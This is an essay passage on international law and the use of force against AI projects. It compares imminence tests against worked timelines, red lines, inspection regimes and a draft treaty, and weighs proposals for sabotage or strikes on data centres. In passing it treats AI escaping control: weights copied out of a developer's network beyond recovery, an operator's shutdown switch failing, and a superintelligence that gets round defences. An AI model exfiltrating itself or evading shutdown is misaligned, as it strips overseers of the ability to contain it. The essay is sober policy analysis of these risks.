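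A company that publishes a model still has not decided to attack a particular state. It intends other people to use the model, mostly for harmless work, and doesn't know who they will be. Even if one of them will almost certainly misuse it, that person may not have decided to attack yet either. The state also has three weeks to show the company its evidence, ask a court or the company's government to delay the release, and start repairing its own systems.

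A secret transfer could be different. If a government were about to give a model to an armed group that had already planned an attack with it, a threatened state could claim self-defence much as in Deeks's example of nuclear weapons bound for terrorists. The state would need concrete intelligence about the transfer and the plan, and it would have to act before the file left the building. It might have only 13 minutes from the start of copying, so in practice it would have to know about the transfer beforehand.

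Under the factor-based test, harm is more probable and closer in time than it was before release. But the last of Bethlehem's factors, whether there will be later opportunities to act effectively, now counts against the threatened state. Although few or no such opportunities may remain, bombing the developer today may also be ineffective.

### Force that can't prevent the harm

Lawyers debating necessity usually focus on the alternatives to force, but once a model has been published, a more basic problem is whether force would work. Wilmshurst's third principle requires that force be needed to end an attack or avert an imminent one. Suppose a state fears an attack by one of the ten thousand people who have downloaded a model, and bombs the data centre where the developer trained it. The attacker's copy is untouched, so the bombing neither ends nor averts the attack and can't be necessary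 for either purpose, however terrible the attack would be.

A state that used force to punish the developer or discourage others from publishing similar models might succeed, but it wouldn't be acting in self-defence. The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018) states that force used for punishment, revenge or reprisal is illegal.

A government could object that this asks too much of defensive force, since an air force that destroys half of an enemy's missiles has surely defended its country even though the threat remains. The comparison holds where the damage depends on how many copies are running. If a hostile state were using a large data centre to run thousands of hacking agents, destroying it would reduce the attack even if the weights survived elsewhere. But destroying ten copies achieves almost nothing if one remaining copy is enough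 to do the harm. Anyone with a surviving copy of the weights can also replace the others by copying it, which an enemy can't do with a missile.

### A model still held by one operator

Necessity is easier to show when a single operator has the only copies and runs the model on its own machines, because destroying or disconnecting those machines would cut off every user.

The war of 2026 provided a test of sorts in March, when Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another landed near a third in Bahrain, damaging it (Fortune, 2026). Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held "exclusively" in one of its three UAE zones. But *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. *War in the Middle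 East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the wide disruption to simultaneous damage at several sites, which defeated the usual arrangements for shifting work between them.

An attacker can destroy data permanently only by hitting every place where it is stored. A model is easier to back up than a company's records, which change every minute. The weights stay the same until the developer trains a new version, so one drive in a safe is a complete backup. The operator would still need new chips to run the model, so a strike might stop it for weeks or months. If someone were using the model for an attack, an interruption of that length could be enough to defend the target.

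But the operator can switch the model off far faster than anyone could bomb it. A state would have to ask the operator to do so before using force, unless asking was plainly hopeless. If the operator had lost control and its switch had failed, as OpenAI's did in September, the operator's government would probably want the machines disconnected. That government could cut the power or invite foreign help, and force used with its consent wouldn't need to be justified as self-defence.

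The case for self-defence is strongest when the operator's government refuses to act while somebody on its territory is about to use the model in an attack. Even then, the threatened state would need good evidence that the operator had the only copies, or at least that nobody could run another copy in time to carry out the attack. Inspectors might be able to count the copies on the operator's machines, but they would struggle to prove that nobody had taken one home on a drive.

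## Could another state detect, decide and act in time?

Someone with a fast connection can copy a large model in 13 minutes, and no government could decide on an air strike that quickly. At earlier stages a threatened state may have weeks or months, so whether it can act in time depends largely on R, its response time. R includes the time needed to confirm the sign, try means other than force, decide and act. Governments rarely say how long each of these takes, and no state has openly attacked another to stop it from building an AI model, so the evidence comes from older crises and from exercises in which officials and experts respond to invented crises.

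### How a state spends its response time

How quickly analysts can confirm a sign depends on whether they know what they are looking for. On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and analysts identified the missiles the next day because they knew what such missiles looked like. The Syrian reactor at Al-Kibar was harder to assess. Israel obtained photographs from inside the building in about March 2007, and American agencies agreed that it was a reactor, but they had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. An AI project is more like the reactor, because outsiders can recognise a data centre without knowing what it is for. Even OpenAI, which had the weights and all the training records, needed 26 days to confirm how dangerous Astra was.

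Players in a RAND exercise had the same difficulty. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a game about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. The players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that an American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted government support. In both turns, they had to judge whether technical claims were true. They also wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

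Two Moonshots is one of nine scenarios that RAND had run 52 times when Rich Girven described the series. Each session lasts two hours, so it can show what people argue about but not how many weeks they would argue in a real government. The games also end with a recommendation. In another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the players stand in for the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A real president might reject their advice or ask for more evidence.

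Trying means other than force can take longer than confirming the sign. President Trump gave Iran 60 days to make a deal in 2025. In 2007 the United States and Israel agreed on what the Syrian building was, but President Bush told Israel in July that he preferred to start with diplomacy. Israel bombed the reactor on its own on 6 September, about six months after it had obtained the photographs. The Cuban crisis was much quicker. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, it took effect two days later, and Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles.

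Kennedy had spent the six days before the announcement deciding in secret. Several advisers wanted an air strike at first, and the delay gave the blockade time to win support. A government that thought it had only one day might well have bombed the sites. The RAND players' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who expected AGI to give the first country to develop it a decisive advantage favoured a more aggressive response, and Predd and colleagues note that carrying it out would have meant "short-circuiting" the government's usual processes. Players who worried more about the technology itself were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

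R is therefore partly a choice. A government that believes the point of no return is near will shorten its response, and it will be tempted to do so by skipping checks, which makes a mistake more likely, and by skipping diplomacy, which weakens its legal case.

The attack may take a single night, but planning it takes much longer. The United States and Israel spent months planning the strikes of February 2026. Hendrycks and Khoja think much of the preparation for an attack on AI projects happens anyway, because agencies already have a mandate to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. If so, the last part of R may be short in a crisis. Standing plans shorten the other parts less, and a target list goes out of date when a developer rents chips somewhere else.

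If confirmation took as long as it did with OpenAI, and a deadline as long as Iran's followed, 86 days would pass before a state decided whether to act. Some of these steps could overlap, and Kennedy went from photographs to a blockade of Cuba in ten days. Two months is a fairly optimistic estimate of how long a state would need to respond to an AI project, though not an absurd one.

### Stokes's proposal to rehearse

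The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published the most detailed recent proposal for preparing such a response on 27 August 2026. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) is by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes does not predict whether AGI will arrive. He supposes that it exists or is about to, and asks what the United States and China would do in each of four phases:

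- both states are pursuing AGI;
- one state is on the cusp of it;
- one state has it and the other does not;
- both states have it.

Stokes wants the United States to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the "key performance thresholds" of leading models. He also recommends a rehearsal in which officials would work out when and how Washington could block a Chinese AGI project. If China gets there first, he wants the United States to be ready to steal the technology or reverse-engineer it. He recommends diplomatic channels too, and notes that in May 2026 the two countries' leaders told their representatives to set one up for AI. If a channel were already working when a crisis began, the two sides could start talking at once.

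Better tracking would provide the first reliable sign earlier and rehearsal would shorten R, but neither would provide a legal ground for intervening. An intervention to stop China before it has AGI targets an ability that does not exist yet, regardless of who might later use it or why. Any force used would be preventive unless the United States could also show that China had decided to attack. Stokes argues that stealing Chinese AGI technology would be legally justified because China has allegedly stolen American technology, but that argument could not justify bombing the data centre.

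The tracking would also be limited because outsiders can count chips but rarely see test results, which are more informative. Stokes himself warns that the phases might blur together if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable". In that case Washington might not know whether China was still pursuing AGI or on the cusp of it. An exercise skips the hardest part of the problem if the players are told at the start which phase they are in. Two Moonshots has a milder version of this weakness because its players get their warning from an intelligence report, which they can at least doubt.

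Press coverage focused on the military options. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks on a leading state's AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also wants the government to consider bombing Chinese data centres, possibly before China has AGI. According to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event a week after publication, he said American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

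The idea drew an objection from William Hartung, who studies the arms trade for a non-profit called the Project on Government Oversight: any strike would risk a war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centres because of uses that may never come about. Such an attack would come close to the lawyers' definition of preventive force.

Stokes could answer that planning a strike is different from recommending one, and that officials who study the option calmly may discover it wouldn't work. That is a good reason to hold the exercise. But a government in a crisis tends to use the plans it has, and if it has rehearsed a strike more thoroughly than a negotiation, the strike will be quicker to carry out. The exercise would be safer if it tested how the government would learn that its warning was wrong.

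### False alarms and missed signs

A government watching a rival's AI project can mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one or fail to notice a dangerous one. Arnold argues that both mistakes are likely and that either could be disastrous. Suppose the government has incomplete evidence that its rival is close to superintelligence. It can wait for better evidence and risk being permanently dominated by the rival, or attack and risk starting a needless war. Arnold thinks the fear of permanent defeat would push governments towards attacking.

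A hypothetical example shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose a government considers permanent defeat 10 times as bad as a war with its rival. It must attack now or never, an attack would certainly work, and holding back would mean defeat if the threat is real. On average, the government does better to attack whenever the probability that the threat is real is above 10 per cent. If it attacks at 11 per cent, it will be wrong about the threat in 89 cases out of 100. If it considers defeat 100 times as bad as war, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. No reading of imminence permits force on that basis, and Wright's requirement of clear evidence rules it out.

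The result depends heavily on how bad defeat would be compared with war. The political scientist James Fearon argues that defeat would be less complete than many people fear. His essay appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon thinks a state with AGI still could not reliably destroy a well-protected nuclear force or build a perfect defence against one, so it could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, however rich it became. Stokes also denies that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a state would have to turn it into useful work at an acceptable cost. If they are right, a war between nuclear powers could easily be worse than losing the race, in which case even the certainty of losing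 would not justify an attack. But their arguments concern a rival that controls its AI, so they are less reassuring to someone who expects the AI to escape control.

Leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that a leader who wrongly expects a rival to gain an overwhelming advantage has the same motive to attack as one who is right. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Mueller's RAND colleagues Burdette and Demelash, examines what makes such a war more or less likely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma in their findings (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*). Telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make war more likely, but keeping it from them seems plainly irresponsible. The dilemma is real, but a government that knows nothing about AI is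 also more likely to panic when it learns how powerful the technology may become.

Efforts to avoid one mistake can cause the other. A rival that fears sabotage has good reason to understate its progress, so Arnold expects disinformation as well as secrecy. A government that expects its rival to lie will discount reassuring evidence and so raise more false alarms. The government can spy more, but the rival may mistake the spying for an attempt to steal its technology. Each side may also conclude that the other is about to attack its data centres and that it should attack first.

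A state with good evidence of an approaching missile strike on its data centres faces an ordinary armed attack, with known weapons and an identifiable decision to use them. It could therefore have a better claim to anticipatory self-defence than the state that planned the strike because it feared a future model.

In her contribution to the collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a fast race to AGI could be safer than a slow one if states can observe each other's test results and the scale of their computing. She thinks the danger lies mainly in the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can't judge one another's abilities or intentions and may find it rational to strike early. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, disagrees in the next essay. He argues that competition already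 makes companies cut corners, and that a faster race would leave even the developers knowing less about their models. He notes that outside testing before a release often lasts days or weeks, whereas companies sometimes used to hold a finished model back for many months. Kreps accepts that a state could be at a disadvantage if it opened up while its rival stayed secretive. This is a serious problem for her proposal, which depends on openness.

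### Would an attack end a project or only delay it?

The hypothetical costs used so far assume that an attack works. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was an early critique of the idea that states could keep one another in check by sabotage. Mazarr has since restated the critique in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that there are too many targets, that the intelligence would be too unreliable to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for when to attack.

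MIRI's essay on deterrence reaches a similar view about targets. Its author expects attacks to slow a project rather than stop it, because the developer can go back to an earlier copy of the model and several organisations may own the chips it uses. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The author has also watched tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other, and both sides usually carried on at a slower pace. Neither sabotage nor even military strikes halted AI development in any of these exercises. The author admits that the sample is small, and the results depend partly on what the designers of an exercise assume about repairs and backups.

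The calculation changes a great deal if an attack only delays the project. If war is a loss of 1 and defeat a loss of 10, an attack that prevents half of the expected loss from defeat is worthwhile only if the threat is at least 20 per cent likely. If the attack prevents only a tenth of that loss, the state gains nothing by attacking, even when it is certain of the threat.

A delay can help a state that needs, say, six months to repair its software, finish its own model or negotiate a limit that binds both sides. It could also defeat an attack that the rival had planned for a particular date, much as destroying the bridges in front of an army might. But if the rival can rebuild, the state will soon face the same choice again, as Israel and the United States did over Iran within nine months. The second choice may be harder, because a developer that has lost one data centre will probably scatter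 its chips and tighten its secrecy, so the next reliable sign will come later, if at all.

MIRI also doubts that threatening to delay the project would deter a government that expected superintelligence to secure its future permanently. To deter such a government, another state would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI as well. The aim would then be to punish the country rather than to stop the project, and states have no right to use force as punishment.

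A covert attack reduces the risk of war but creates a legal problem. Mueller observes that sabotage can be cheap and hard to trace, so a state may try it even when it expects to fail. However, Article 51 requires states to report measures of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. If a government used force secretly and denied it, it could hardly claim self-defence and also meet this duty.

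### A worked timeline

In this hypothetical timeline, a rival state's developer starts a training run at month 0. The model crosses a dangerous capability threshold at month 3, and staff begin using it internally at month 4. Outsiders get their first reliable sign at month 6, two months after internal use began. That lag is shorter than the three months Australia waited to hear about the Medicare breach. The timeline also assumes that a threatened state needs two months to respond.

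This section also assumes that the rival's government has decided to attack and that the threatened state can prove it. No such proof yet exists for any AI project, and without it the last-window test cannot be met on any date. The assumption favours the threatened state, but it isolates the question of timing.

Suppose first that the rival plans to release the model in an attack at month 13 and that nobody can contain the harm once the attack begins. The point of no return is then month 13, so a two-month response has to start by month 11. The state was warned at month 6, which gives it five months to begin a response that would succeed.

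The law allows much less. Under the last-window test, the state may use force only at its last chance to act effectively. If that chance lasts two weeks, the window runs from month 10.5 to month 11. At month 6 the state knows of the danger and could act effectively, but it must wait because it will have later chances. Under the strict temporal test, it must wait until the attack is about to begin, in the last week before month 13. A response that started then would finish more than seven weeks after the attack.

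The state can improve on this by checking, negotiating and planning while it waits. If it has finished all of that by month 12 and needs only three days to strike, even the strict temporal test leaves it four days to spare, but only if it can see the attack coming a week ahead. A model already inside the target's networks might attack without such warning.

Now suppose the point of no return comes much earlier. At month 4.5, two weeks after internal use begins, copies of the model leave the developer's network and nobody can find them all. The rival still plans to attack at month 13, but outsiders can't prevent the attack after month 4.5, so a two-month response has to start by month 2.5. At that point the model has not crossed the threshold, so the rival does not yet have the capability to attack, and the first reliable sign won't appear until month 6.

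Better intelligence would not make the last-window test work in this second case. At month 2.5, even a spy in the developer's office could report only that a run was under way and might produce something dangerous. The capability will exist by the state's last chance to start responding only if the time between the threshold and the point of no return is at least as long as the response time. Here that gap is six weeks, and the state needs two months to respond.

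### Changing one number at a time

Each row of the next table changes one number in the first version of the timeline and leaves the others as they were.

| What changes | When the state could start a response that succeeds | Last chance to start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Months 6 to 11 | Month 11 |
| Outsiders learn at month 3, as soon as the model crosses the threshold | Months 3 to 11 | Month 11 |
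| Outsiders learn at month 10 | Months 10 to 11 | Month 11 |
| Outsiders learn at month 12 | Never | Month 11, before the sign |
| The response takes 6 months | Months 6 to 7 | Month 7 |
| The response takes 8 months | Never | Month 5, before the sign |
| The response takes 3 days | Month 6 to three days before month 13 | Three days before month 13 |
| The point of no return is month 8 | Month 6 only | Month 6 |
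| The point of no return is month 4.5 | Never | Month 2.5, before the threshold |

Earlier warning gives the state more time for peaceful measures, but it does not bring forward the date when the last-window test permits force. A state warned at month 3 still has to wait until about month 11 to use force. It can use the extra time to repair its software or persuade the rival to stop, and if it succeeds, it will not need to use force.

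The faster a state can respond, the longer it must wait before it may lawfully strike. A state that needs two months has its last chance at month 11. If it needs only three days, its last chance comes three days before month 13, so it must wait almost two months longer. This follows from the idea of a last chance, but it could give a government a perverse reason to exaggerate how slow it is. Heller noticed a similar oddity in the argument over Iran's underground sites.

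The dates when the model crosses the threshold and when internal use begins matter less than they appear to. If the model crossed the threshold at month 5 instead of month 3, the last chance would still be month 11. Starting internal use earlier changes the result only if it brings forward the warning or the point of no return. Automated research might well bring forward the point of no return but not the warning.

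Faster progress in AI would, by itself, shrink the state's window. If every date in the first version came twice as soon, outsiders would learn at month 3 and the point of no return would be month 6.5. Governments would not necessarily decide any faster, so R would still be two months. The window would run from month 3 to month 4.5, which is six weeks instead of five months. If outsiders still learned only at month 6, there would be no window. Kreps's argument for a fast race therefore depends on the openness she assumes.

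The next table applies the legal tests to each stage and compares the two possible points of no return. The response still takes two months, and the rival is still assumed to have decided to attack.

| Stage | Strict temporal test | Last-window test | Factor-based test | Time to respond if no return is month 13? | If it is month 4.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centre, before month 0 | Fails | Fails, no capability | Weak, only the scale of harm and the intent favour force | Yes | Yes, but no sign |
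| Training run starts, month 0 | Fails | Fails, no capability | Weak | Yes | Yes, but no sign |
| Early last chance, month 2.5 | Fails | Fails, no capability | Weak | Yes | Barely, and no sign |
| Threshold crossed, month 3 | Fails | Fails, too early or too late | Stronger, but outsiders don't know | Yes | No |
| Internal use, month 4 | Fails | Fails, too early or too late | Stronger, but outsiders don't know | Yes | No |
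| Outsiders learn, month 6 | Fails | Fails, too early or too late | Arguable, but other means remain | Yes | No |
| Late last chance, month 11 | Fails | Satisfied if no return is month 13 | Strong if other means have failed | Barely | No |
| A week before release in an attack | Satisfied | Last chance gone | Harm is close, but force comes too late | No | No |

The factor-based test is the only one that might permit force between months 6 and 11. Suppose the rival refuses to explain itself at month 7, rejects inspections at month 8 and moves the model closer to its target at month 9. The threatened state could argue that it had run out of reasonable alternatives, even though force might still work at month 11. That argument depends largely on the proof that the rival has decided to attack. Without that proof, the state could show only that the model is dangerous and its developer uncooperative.

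### A state that doesn't know which case it faces

A real government would not know the figures in the last two columns of that table. At month 2.5 it might know that a rival had started a large run, but not whether the point of no return was two months away or more than ten. If it waits for the sign at month 6, it has five months to spare in the slower case but is three and a half months late in the faster one. Only a response that starts by month 2.5 succeeds in both cases.

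The losses assumed earlier show how much this uncertainty can affect a government's decision. Suppose the government thinks there is a 10% chance that the point of no return is month 4.5 and a 90% chance that it is month 13. It expects to learn at month 6 whether the threat is real, and assumes that any attack made before the point of no return will work. Attacking early means a loss of 1 whether or not the threat is real. If the threat is real, waiting carries a 90% chance of losing 1, because the state can still attack later, and a 10% chance of losing 10, because month 6 is too late. The average loss is 1.9. If the threat is not real, waiting loses nothing.

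Attacking early therefore leads to smaller losses on average once the government is more than about 53 per cent sure that the threat is real. If it knew that the point of no return was month 13, waiting would never lead to larger losses than attacking early. With even a one-in-ten chance of the early date, attacking early can be the better choice. If that chance rises to one in two, the government should attack early once it is about 18 per cent sure that the threat is real.

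Force at month 2.5 would be preventive in either case. The dangerous model wouldn't exist yet, and in the more likely case the state would be attacking eight and a half months before its last chance. A government that reasoned this way might be sincere, and might be right about the odds, but it would be attacking because of what a future model could do. It would also have to repeat the calculation for every large run its rival started, and if each run had the same odds, it would attack them all.

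The calculation leaves out everything a state can do between waiting and going to war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or restrict it. Such measures would need no legal justification, and if they worked they could delay the point of no return. If stronger defences moved the early date from month 4.5 to month 8.5, the last chance to start a two-month response would be month 6.5, two weeks after the first reliable sign. That would leave little time, but the state would no longer have to act before the dangerous model existed. Defences might achieve this against hacking, where repaired software can stop copies of a model that nobody can find, but they would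 do much less against a superintelligence that could get round them.

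## Could agreed red lines or inspections create a window?

Stronger defences can postpone the point of no return. Governments could also try to change the other dates by agreement. They could agree on red lines, activities that states declare in advance will justify a response, and draw them at an early stage of development. They could also send inspectors into data centres so that the first reliable sign comes sooner. More than 200 world leaders, Nobel laureates and others have asked for both. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) quotes their call for governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026.

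### Where should the line go?

The MIRI essay on deterrence sets three conditions for a red line. Nobody should be able to reach the danger without crossing the line, and other states must be able to monitor it and explain clearly where it is. A line based on a model's abilities meets all three conditions poorly. A company that only wants a better programming tool may also produce a better AI researcher, and even developers can't reliably predict what their models will be able to do.

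The essay also argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on circular reasoning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a red line if it needs those inspections to detect the crossing. The state could instead threaten something else the rival values, which the essay likens to blackmail.

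MIRI instead proposes drawing the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres, both of which outsiders can watch. People would then wait longer for some of the benefits of AI. Because the leading developers crossed any such line years ago, it can work only if states first agree which data centres may operate and then treat an undeclared one as the violation.

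Hendrycks and Khoja defend vaguer lines. They point out that laws often rely on words like "reasonable" and still influence how people behave, whereas tax law, which is written without such words, is unusually fragile. They think a line can be too vague, though, and give "AGI" as an example. They say governments should start with a rough line and refine it through continuing talks. If the talks fail, they argue, the rival would learn from a first, mild act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

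The comparison with domestic law leaves out the courts. A vague word like "reasonable" is workable there because a judge eventually decides what it means and both sides normally have to accept the ruling. No judge is likely to rule on an AI project before a rival attacks it. Sabotage meant as a message is also hard to defend legally if it amounts to force, because its purpose is to express displeasure rather than to stop an attack. But precise lines have a weakness too, since a developer can stay just below them. The two positions are also fairly close. Hendrycks and Khoja say that inspections would let states enforce more detailed restrictions, so governments could begin with vague lines and make them precise once inspectors were in place.

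### Limits with numbers

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, shows what precise lines would look like. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these limits:

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
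| Training below those limits | Above 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
| Owning AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The last limit supports the others. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many, and the chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Governments would have 120 days to find and declare all larger clusters. The developer would hand over its training code and data before a monitored run, and inspectors could later ask for checkpoints or order a pause.

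The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient. Without that ban, algorithms could keep improving threefold a year. Two years from now, training with 10²⁴ operations would then achieve what takes nine times as many today.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder treaty, under which developers could still train models above a compute threshold, but only under strict oversight. A network of government AI safety institutes would supervise audits of the developers' models, security and management. This oversight would give other governments earlier warning, but crossing the threshold would be lawful, so doing so would not strengthen the case for using force.

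One assumption behind MIRI's draft is already out of date. According to its notes, verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that nobody is using an old one for dangerous work. This difference hardly mattered in August 2025, because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research very much. By October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. A treaty signed now would therefore have to control how developers use the models they already have. This monitoring, according to the notes, becomes harder as models improve and might become impossible.

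### What can inspectors verify?

Inspectors could probably verify much of what happens at a declared site. In the 2026 experiments, probes on a chip's power cable detected nearly all training, even when the operator tried to disguise it. The draft agreement adds cameras, declarations of what the chips are doing, and repeat runs of some of that work to check the declarations. If inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off. Governments already permanently monitor some private businesses. Every commercial nuclear plant in the United States has two resident inspectors, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without an inspector present. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are similarly optimistic that governments can constrain the development of leading models in ways that independent auditors can check.

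Occasional visits would be too slow. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities. That averages roughly one per facility every five months. In the fast version of the worked timeline, the point of no return comes four and a half months after training starts, so a project could start training and pass that point between two visits. The IAEA also has more than 1,400 cameras, and inspectors of AI projects would need to rely heavily on similar equipment.

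Undeclared sites are the harder problem. The next table shows the draft's judgements about how easily states could find a cluster, alongside the time that cluster would take to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations under the draft's assumptions about chip speed.

| H100-equivalents | Can other states find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours |
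| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Hard at about this size and below | 4 months |

A cluster of 1,000 chips might therefore escape notice and still exceed the limit in under two weeks. The limit is deliberately cautious, so a model that exceeded it would not necessarily be dangerous. But if inspectors found the cluster a month later, the model would probably already be finished.

The draft allows *challenge inspections* of suspicious sites, at most 20 a year in any one country. The host has to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles that leave. But they can't search a network cable in the same way, and a model can be sent out through one in minutes. A bigger problem is that a challenge inspection requires consensus on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its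 own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies, and the draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum.

### What the test-ban talks showed

States may reject inspections even when the technology is good. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws lessons from the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government chose its number according to how much doubt it would tolerate, not by scientific calculation. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which most needed inspectors.

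Daley imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance but doesn't limit them. Even this would reveal secrets, because an inspector who checks how many chips a run uses may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Each side would restrict access to protect these secrets, which would leave more doubt about whether the other was cheating. Opponents at home could use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which would reveal still more. Better AI tools both ease and worsen the problem, since software that spots a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless records.

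Daley mainly proposes designing monitoring to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a state has complied, and letting the inspected state check what information the inspectors kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited tests, but nobody has shown that the method would work against a hostile government. Daley also recommends joint trials before negotiators harden their positions. The scientists who developed the monitoring system for the later nuclear test ban spent two decades on their trials, which is far too long for AI.

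The politics have become harder since then. According to FAS's *Inspections Without Inspectors*, Russia has suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, and opposes intrusive inspections. FAS proposes relying on satellites and other remote sensing instead. This may work for missile silos, but not for checking how a data centre is used. A study by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight.

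Daley also thinks the side that expects to win has little reason to give a warning. If a small lead could become permanent, the leader gains by hiding its progress, even if the follower wants an agreement. A government that believes an intelligence recursion would be decisive would therefore be most eager for inspections when it is behind and least willing to allow them when it is ahead.

### The fast case with inspectors

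Even if the inspections work, in the fast case a state that needs two months to respond must start by month 2.5 to finish before the point of no return at month 4.5.

| What inspectors report | When other states learn | Time left before the last chance to start |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use, within a week | Month 4.25 | None, seven weeks too late |
| The capability threshold, within a week | Month 3.25 | None, three weeks too late |
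| The start of training, after three months | Month 3 | None, two weeks too late |
| The start of training, within a week | Month 0.25 | Two and a quarter months |
| An undeclared cluster, a month before training | A month before month 0 | Three and a half months |

Even prompt reports of internal use come too late, because the last chance to respond has passed by the time that use begins. Daley likewise calls a violation discovered only after the model has been trained and copied "information, not a warning". A red line at the start of training leaves enough time to respond only if inspectors discover the run quickly. Moving the line there achieves nothing if the developer can hide the run for two and a half months.

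An agreement could also shorten the time needed to respond. The draft gives a suspected state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If such deadlines and advance planning cut the response from two months to one, the last chance to start it would move from month 2.5 to month 3.5. If inspectors then reported at month 3.25 that the threshold had been reached, there would be a week left to start. The dangerous model would already exist, so even the last-window test could permit force, assuming that the rival has decided to attack and others can prove it.

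That is the only version of the fast case in which inspections create a window without any change in the law, and it depends on inspectors reporting quickly. OpenAI took 26 days to confirm how dangerous Astra was. If inspectors took as long, their report would come at about month 3.9, more than a week after the last chance had passed.

### What Article XII would permit

At the start of training, there is time to act, but no reading of imminence permits force, because the dangerous model doesn't exist yet. Article XII of the draft agreement is meant to provide a legal basis for acting at that stage. It would let a party take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military strikes. The party would need "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in breach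 of the treaty.

In Article XII, "imminently" describes the forbidden *activity*, whereas in the law of self-defence it describes an attack. A developer that planned to start a banned training run next Monday would meet the Article XII test, even though the model might be months from completion and might never be used against anyone.

The draft also requires the parties to assume that unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits is meant to create superintelligence. A company that secretly used 4 × 10²⁴ operations on a model like DeepSeek-R1 would therefore count as pursuing superintelligence, even if it only wanted a cheaper chatbot. This assumption replaces proof of intent, and the difficulty of proving intent is why the last-window test fails at every earlier stage. However, the draft assumes only an intention to build something dangerous, which is still different from a decision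 to attack.

Before taking Protective Actions, parties normally have to try other measures, such as economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The article makes an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which it does not define. Sanctions can take months to work, so in the fast case a government could always invoke the exception. General law is stricter, because a state has to show that peaceful measures would fail. The drafters hope that the treaty's short deadlines will persuade parties to wait for a ruling, but they concede that no treaty can prevent a state from acting when it thinks its safety requires it.

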